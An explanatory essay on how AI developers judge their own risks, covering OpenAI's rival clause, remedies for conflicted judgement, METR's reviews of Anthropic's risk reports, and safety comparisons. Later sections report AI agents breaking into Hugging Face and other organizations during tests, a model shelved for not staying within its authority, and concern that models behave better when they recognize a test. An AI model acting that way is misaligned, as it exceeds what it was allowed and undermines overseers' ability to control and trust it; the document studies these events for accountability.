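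### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI allowed for weaker safeguards in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with high or critical dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

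OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's unprotected system would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do. This is often true of deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, a refusal by ChatGPT achieves less. But the clause also covers AI systems that improve themselves, where one of OpenAI's concerns is losing control of the system. The argument is much weaker in that case, because another company's loss of control wouldn't make OpenAI's any less harmful, and two uncontrolled systems would probably be more dangerous than one.

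Writing the clause in advance has an advantage, even though a suspicious reader would call it an excuse prepared early. In the bargaining experiment, people who read the file before learning which side they were on were much less biased than those who knew from the start. OpenAI knew which company it was writing for, but not which rival would trigger the clause or which product launch would depend on it. OpenAI will find it harder to bend conditions it wrote in 2025 than conditions written in the middle of a race to launch.

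The conditions are still fairly weak. OpenAI only has to stay more protective than the rival, which is a low standard if the rival is reckless. The developer in the invented example had to be at least a quarter less dangerous than its competitor just to break even. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic is stricter here. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report.

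OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause. It could have cited xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 without the usual safety report as a pretext, but that same month it treated its new ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and applied the stricter safeguards. This is some evidence that the clause is more than an excuse to weaken safeguards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some work for safety reasons in 2026.

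If OpenAI ever uses the clause, three things would show whether its stated reason is the real one. Outside testers should be able to confirm that the rival's system is as dangerous and as poorly protected as OpenAI says. OpenAI should relax the safeguards that the rival's release has made less useful, not simply the most expensive ones. And it should restore them if the rival improves or withdraws its system, which a company looking for an excuse would have little reason to do.

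Another weakness of both policies is that one careless rival can be enough to loosen them. Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, it has to match its competitors only if all of them can make a strong case for safety, and OpenAI may relax its rules if just one developer is careless. If a company has four rivals and each has a 20% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If ordinary suspicion leads the company to assume 30% for each rival, its estimate rises to 76%. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously should limit this error, provided that someone other than OpenAI can check them.

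## Which remedies for conflicted judgement have worked in other fields

Lawyers, financial advisers, pollution auditors and bond raters often have a stake in judgements that other people rely on, and researchers have tested several ways to reduce the resulting bias. The best-supported remedy is a package of reforms that stops a company from choosing its own inspector or setting the inspector's pay. Asking people to argue against their own position works well in the laboratory but has failed at least once among professionals with real cases. Disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes helps and sometimes makes advice worse. Telling people that they are prone to bias, or asking them to be fair, has almost no effect.

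### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two similar-sounding instructions for reducing bias. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Earlier work had shown that both camps think better of whichever study agrees with them. The researchers asked some students to weigh the evidence fairly and impartially, like a judge or juror, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had pointed the other way. The request for fairness didn't reduce the bias, as Stark and Milyavsky (2019) note in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, but the other instruction eliminated it.

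A student who hears "be fair" presumably thinks she is being fair already, so she has nothing to change. Considering the opposite gives her a specific task that brings up evidence she would otherwise skip. Similarly, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people answering general-knowledge questions became less overconfident after listing reasons their answers might be wrong.

Babcock and colleagues used the same idea when they asked students in the motorcycle lawsuit to list the weaknesses of their own case. The list cut the gap between the two sides' predictions by 79%. Of the pairs who made the list, 4% failed to settle within half an hour, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Average legal costs fell from $27,308 to $13,478. But only 23 pairs made the list, so the remaining bias could have been anywhere from zero to about $17,000.

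The students who made the list also read a warning that people in their position tend to overlook weaknesses, but warnings alone had failed before, so the list probably made the difference. Experience isn't a good substitute for the list either. A litigant would have to go to trial many times to notice that his predictions were too optimistic, and even then he could blame the judges.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools, who played lawyers rather than litigants. Listing weaknesses again reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's award, even among students who strongly disliked ambiguity and were more biased to begin with. But it didn't remove the bias in what they considered a fair settlement.

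Whether a rival would take an AI developer's place is a prediction, so the developer's staff might judge it more accurately after listing reasons why no rival would. Whether their company deserves to lead is closer to a question of fairness, and such a list may not help them there.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to predict how their own pending cases would turn out. Some first wrote down reasons why they might not reach their goals, but their predictions were no better than the others'. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a real case may resist the exercise. The head of an AI company has far more invested than a law student with a 27-page case file, so the result from practicing lawyers may be the better guide to how well the exercise would work there. But this is only one study, and the exercise takes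 little time, so it may still be worth trying.

A list of weaknesses is also easier to write honestly if nobody hostile will read it. In the lawsuit experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists. A memo in which an AI company's staff explain why they may be the most dangerous developer would interest journalists, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers. The company could reasonably keep it private, but then outsiders would have to take the company's word that the exercise was serious.

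### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, partly because it is easy and doesn't require anyone to give up the conflicting interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and paid them more for accurate estimates. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely.

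Advisers who earned more if the estimator was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more if the estimator guessed high suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know about this conflict and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

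Cain and colleagues suggested that an adviser who expects the estimator to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate, or that he may feel he has given fair warning and can now say what he likes. The second explanation is a form of moral licensing, for which the general evidence has weakened, so strategic exaggeration may explain more of the result. Either way, an estimator who learns of a conflict knows in which direction to correct the advice but not by how much.

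Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more obliged to follow his advice, because refusing would imply that they thought him corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

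Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, so that they had nothing to disclose. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients of the advice could punish a dishonest adviser. Sah (2019) found that it could reduce bias where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine.

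An AI developer is unlikely to benefit from most of this. It can disclose that its staff own shares worth billions, but it can't easily get rid of the shares, and members of the public can't avoid the effects of frontier AI research by switching to another developer. Disclosure is more promising for people who can still avoid a conflict. A safety researcher who had to announce every payment from an AI company might decline some of them.

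### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its dirtier plants to file a yearly environmental audit by an auditor the plant hires and pays itself. No audit firm could inspect the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even with these safeguards, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while sampling a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000.

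Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system, as described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor, randomly put about half under the new system for two years, and left the rest under the old one.

The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover honest work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. At that rate, an auditor who faked ten reports had an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. In the second year, auditors were also paid according to how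 closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked plants under both systems, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors reported just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
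| Soot and dust readings that re-checks found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of re-checks found levels above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although an excess of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit shows that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

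The change made auditors' reports of compliance much more reliable. Under the old system, re-checks found 56% of all readings within the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as within it. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, about 66% of the passes they reported were real (56 / (56 + 29)). If they had falsely passed only 5% of readings, about 92% would have been real.

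Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. So the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for reform in industries with few qualified inspectors, such as AI safety testing.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

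The reason seems to be that the regulator was lenient with small violations. Under 10% of readings less than 1.5 times the limit led to a threat of closure or an order to cut off the power, compared with more than 70% of readings above ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report, and they were the ones that cleaned up. An accurate report on an AI company would likewise change little if nobody was prepared to act on it.

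Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but they didn't randomize when it started. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could take the money without reporting more accurately, and one who faced re-checks but still needed plants to hire him would have a reason to be lenient.

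The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor and each plant pays a fixed price. Duflo and her colleagues belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it has an interest in the reform's success, and its account gives no figures for how accurate the audits have been since. Under these rules, a company can still pay for its own inspection, as long as it can't choose the inspector or vary the fee.

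The Gujarat experiment is an imperfect guide to AI because many of its auditors were apparently making up data, which makes it better evidence about lying than about sincere bias. Re-checks would catch both, because an honest mistake doesn't match the second measurement any better than a dishonest one. Random assignment should also weaken an inspector's loyalty, since she didn't win the client and can't keep it. But in the valuation experiments, advisers on a flat fee were biased merely because they had a side, so paying an inspector independently may not be enough if she comes to side with the company.

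The other difference is that a college can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but nobody can re-measure the chance of catastrophe. A re-check could establish whether an AI model resisted the attacks that an evaluator said it resisted, but not whether those were the right attacks to try.

### What happened when borrowers paid for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to buy these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds. Moody's made the change a few years before Standard & Poor's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's was charging borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference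 disappeared.

More recent comparisons support the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who compared how two teams at a single agency assessed complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and disagreements between the two predicted later downgrades. Both teams had the same employer, so even a company that can't hire outsiders might improve its judgement by consulting employees who don't deal with customers.

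The best-known failure came with the housing crash. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest can't fully explain the failure, because many people with no ratings to sell also misjudged the housing market, including mortgage bankers buying homes for themselves. But the agencies had a strong reason not to look too hard for mistakes in models that were bringing in so much business.

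In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system in which a board would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, much as Gujarat's software assigns an auditor to each plant. The final law only required a study of the system, and borrowers still choose who rates them. The Gujarat researchers said in 2013 that they knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. The companies under inspection have little reason to want the remedy with the best evidence.

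### Tests a developer could apply to itself

An AI developer could check whether it is fooling itself without waiting for a regulator. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders says a developer is racing if it does something it would otherwise consider harmful on the grounds that the world is better off if it wins than if someone else does. He suggests rules for anyone who makes this lesser-evil claim. Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leaders, so he isn't neutral about the company, but readers can judge his rules on their merits.

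One remedy is an exit strategy. The developer should write down when it would stop racing, for example if it had a large enough lead or if it or its rivals changed so that its victory would do less good. Saunders doesn't expect a company to stop all work at that point; it could switch from making its models more capable to making the existing ones more reliable.

A more demanding version would have the developer write down what would show that it is not the more responsible company. One condition might be that outside testers get dangerous help from its model more often than from a named rival's. Another might be that it releases a model after less testing than the rival gave a similar one. The document needs a date, and someone outside the company needs to hold it and decide whether the conditions have been met. Otherwise, a company that failed the test could decide that the conditions had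 been naive.

Medicine offers some evidence that researchers report fewer favourable results when they must name their outcome measure in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But researchers who have to name their outcome beforehand can't search the results for a flattering one, whereas a developer that defines "responsible" only after seeing its record can choose a definition that flatters it.

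Saunders tried this on himself by drafting his principles before reading Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He then found that the position conflicted with two of his principles, and was glad he had written them first because he could see the conflict clearly.

Another self-test is to ask whether the developer would accept its own argument from a rival. This has the most direct experimental support of the self-tests, because it closely resembles the instruction that eliminated the bias in the death-penalty study. As in the test suggested for Anthropic's policy change, staff could put a competitor's name on the memo that justifies a risky decision and show it to colleagues who haven't seen the original.

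If the colleagues reject the memo when it carries the rival's name, the company has to point to a difference between itself and the rival that outsiders can confirm, such as a better record of keeping promises. If they accept it, the memo still doesn't show that the company is the lesser evil, because an argument that works equally well for every developer can't show that any one of them is. Anthropic's claim that a company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace would also justify xAI in continuing, unless Anthropic adds evidence that it is more careful than xAI.

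The third self-test is to give the judgement to people who own no shares in the company. Saunders thinks that, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part in risky decisions. He also doubts that anyone who has spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. The bias found in flat-fee advisers supports his view, so selling all her shares doesn't make an employee an adequate judge. A better panel would be made up of outsiders who are paid a fixed fee and not chosen by the company. They would read the evidence about several developers before hearing any developer's conclusions. Removing the companies' names from the file would help, though experts would probably recognize some of them.

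The panel would also need to know how much better the developer has to be. Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times the costs wouldn't justify a serious risk to other people, while ten times might, if the developer was confident that its estimates weren't off by a factor of ten. In the earlier invented example, staying in the race added 2 percentage points of risk by speeding it up and saved 3 points compared with leaving. That ratio of 1.5 would fail his test, even though staying was the lesser evil by the developer's own figures. His standard may be too strict for someone who really faces a reckless rival, because stopping also exposes other people to risk. But the small biases in the research on self-serving judgement could easily reverse a ratio of 1.5 and would be much less likely to reverse a ratio of ten.

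No AI developer appears to have published the results of a name swap or a list of findings that would show it to be the less responsible company. Nobody seems to have tested either exercise experimentally on AI staff. Developers have come closer to the other proposals. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic, but their job is to elect directors and approve certain decisions, not to rule on whether the company should be in the race.

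OpenAI has had a written exit condition since 2018. Its charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. Saunders says the clause seemed mostly unrealistic. He saw no other serious effort to follow his rules about racing while he worked there, though he gives OpenAI partial credit for a separate, unsuccessful attempt at an alternative to racing. The clause also lets OpenAI decide which rivals are safety-conscious, so a company that underrates its rivals would never find one that qualified.

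## What checks on AI developers have found

Most developers still assess their own work, but outsiders have begun to check some of those assessments. The most detailed checks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. In March, May and November 2026, it published reviews of Anthropic's written assessments of the dangers of its own models. Each time, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found weaknesses in how Anthropic had reached or presented that conclusion.

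### Right conclusions from weak evidence

The March review covered sabotage, meaning harm a model causes by acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR had doubts about Anthropic's tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, and because METR knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

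In May METR considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including research on AI. A model that could do this might speed up AI development until nobody could keep it safe. Anthropic judged the risk very low, but METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a whole field during months of public use.

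Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's own tests of its ability to automate R&D, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to rule a danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

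Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. That may be true, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, and by not going back to them, Anthropic made the same mistake as the students who retested their strips of paper only after bad news.

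Following up on only one kind of answer can make confused respondents seem nearly unanimous. Suppose the question is so unclear that each of the 16 has a 30% chance of giving a high answer each time. About five will give one at first. If the company asks only those five again, one or two will repeat their high answer, so nearly all 16 will seem to agree on a low answer. If it asks all 16 again, it will still get about five high answers.

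METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, surveying more of them and wording the questions neutrally, all of which would take little effort. It also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

### Twice as fast

In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Doubling the pace of progress was a threshold in its safety policy. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by the time it reached that threshold, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely.

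*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public wording with the private version that METR read. The private estimate was just below a factor of two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold. According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

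METR spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

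The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. His estimate of the speedup was 1.4 times after allowing for that. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but Anthropic removed most of the other reasons from the published report, so readers can't check them.

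METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Its conclusion is more believable because the team changed its mind after seeing the data instead of finding what it had predicted. METR acknowledges that it might still have overestimated the change if Anthropic was only catching up after a slow period.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It has good reason to distrust such reports, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

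Even an accurate twelvefold figure would be compatible with METR's estimate. An employee who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. If the work that AI speeds up originally took 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and the other 45% takes as long as before, overall progress is faster by:

1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2

Someone who took the poll result for the company's rate of progress would therefore overestimate it about sixfold.

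### Which way the errors lean

Self-serving bias should produce errors that favor whoever makes them. Three of the faults METR found in Anthropic's safety reports made the danger look smaller: the one-sided follow-up, the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no, and the August wording. If each fault had been equally likely to go either way, all three would lean toward lower risk one time in eight. That is a reason for suspicion, but three errors from one company are weak evidence of a pattern.

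The polls, by contrast, probably overstated the speedup. Self-serving bias explains very little here, because after the event it can be made to fit an error in either direction. The overestimate, for example, could be put down to people liking to feel productive. A simpler explanation is that people lean toward the answer a question invites. Staff in the February survey were asked to help rule out a danger, while colleagues in the polls were asked how much a new tool had helped them.

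Anthropic's financial interests don't clearly explain the August wording either. Crossing the threshold would have brought the company extra work and unwelcome attention. But it was about to sell shares, and investors might have paid more for a business whose research was accelerating.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models. In a document issued the day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, and the one in the prospectus is the more cautious. We can't tell how much METR's report influenced the amendment, because Anthropic had already warned investors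 that it might meet the threshold imminently, and a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits.

Two of METR's findings help in judging whether staying in the race is the lesser evil. METR agreed that the risk was low, which supports a low estimate of Anthropic's own risk, though only for the models METR considered. Its estimate of Anthropic's pace is relevant to how much harm the company does by speeding up the race, because competitors have to hurry to keep up with a company advancing twice as fast. The estimate doesn't measure that harm, which also depends on how much competitors speed up in response.

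### Who controlled the reviews

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

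Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason resembles the lesser-evil claim, since Anthropic is withholding evidence about its own conduct because of what its rivals might do with it. McCandlish may well be right about that danger, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to cut the same passages, as he admits, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular cut. He isn't well placed to settle the question, because he oversees Anthropic's safety policy and holds about 243 million of its shares, according to Financial Express.

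METR also ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal.

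| | May review | Four-company report | November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR ran it and companies volunteered | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who paid | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| What METR saw | The report, a private supplement and answers to its questions | Internal models and private information | 11 weeks of internal data and interviews, with some requests refused |
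| Who could cut the text | Anthropic, which could also block publication | Each company, for its own private information | Anthropic, for any private information |
| What they cut | Nothing | Some supporting details | Most of the most informative evidence |

To its credit, Anthropic did not use its power to block the May review, the most critical of the three. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a draft without being asked, and readers would not find out.

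If developers can withdraw from an assessment without this being disclosed, its report can make the whole industry look safer than it is. In an invented example, half of all developers have a serious safety problem, and 60% of those withdraw, compared with 10% of the rest. Only 31% of the developers left in the report have a serious problem. There is no evidence that any company withdrew from METR's exercise, but its terms would have kept a withdrawal secret.

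METR takes no payment from developers, but it relies on them for access to their models and free use of them, which METR's *Featured Research* page says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the four-company report. It set a high bar for objecting to cuts and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite safety comparisons between the companies, so the one review that looked inside four competing developers provides almost no evidence about which of them is the lesser evil.

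### Grades and incidents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, compares developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its preparation to control AI at least as capable as humans, the category closest to the lesser-evil claim.

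The institute chose the panel, and the companies could not pay for a grade or cut any of the text. But the panel saw mainly public documents and answers to a questionnaire, so the grades partly reflect how much each company publishes. The institute also has ties to the companies. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Musk once gave the institute $10 million, though his company's D suggests that the gift had little influence on its grade.

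The grades support the idea that some developers are more careful than others. They are weaker evidence for any particular company's claim to be the lesser evil, because that depends on which rival would replace it. If OpenAI would take most of Anthropic's place, the relevant comparison is between two companies that both received a C+. A letter grade also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, and these grades were given before the incidents of 2026.

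Other comparisons are weaker. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study of four chatbots in which only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI on their websites. In the technical documents of three of the companies, responsible AI concepts made up 0.004% of the words. Word counts measure how companies present themselves, and the accuracy of that presentation is in doubt.

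The day before Anthropic sold its first shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, present it as highlighting the severe risks of Anthropic's work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has also advised xAI on safety for a token salary. His work for xAI doesn't refute the statement, just as McCandlish's shares don't refute his defense of the cuts. But a statement about one developer can't show that that developer is worse than the others.

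The incidents of 2026 are better evidence because they show how safeguards worked in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It then let METR and another outside group investigate. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September it disclosed a fourth case.

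Both developers lost control of their systems during tests meant to make them safer, and both took time to notice, so neither can use these incidents to show that it is clearly more careful. The number of incidents each company reports isn't a fair measure of safety either. A company that finds and discloses 80% of its six incidents will report about five, while one that finds and discloses 30% of its ten will report three. If Google or Meta reports fewer incidents than OpenAI, its agents may be safer, or it may have looked less hard or disclosed less.

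### Pauses and withheld models

Giving something up for safety is better evidence of a developer's intentions than only promising to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it better against theft and improve its behavior. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four new models between mid-October and 18 November.

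Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody can confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Its author believes something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. It also kept releasing products on schedule, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds bought shares that day, which may explain some of the rise, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a great sacrifice.

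The delay can also be compared with the acceleration that METR estimated. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in one, a gain of one year. Six weeks without any progress would erase 12 weeks of that gain, or 23%. The real figure is smaller, because research continues while the training run waits.

Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and he wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This proposal is consistent with the lesser-evil claim, since a rule that also binds rivals would reduce the danger without Anthropic giving up its lead. But a leading company might also want such a rule because it keeps others from overtaking it. Knowing whether Anthropic would support the rule if it were in second place would help distinguish these motives.

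OpenAI has made sacrifices too. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. The visible delay was therefore a matter of weeks. According to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta also delayed a model that year over safety and security concerns.

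OpenAI's decision to withhold a model suggests that people there can stop a release when a test goes badly, which many outsiders doubted. It also shows that OpenAI had trained a model with a serious fault. This is a reason to think better of the company's caution and perhaps worse of the technology it is building. Rivals that made no such announcement may also have had such models.

These acts also don't distinguish the developers very well, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held something back within a few months of one another, when the incidents had made caution popular. A delay would be more informative if it came when competitors were pushing ahead and outsiders weren't paying attention.

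### Who can overrule a developer's leaders

Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies that are supposed to put the public's interest ahead of profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Because it elects a majority of the board, the trust could in principle replace a reckless chief executive.

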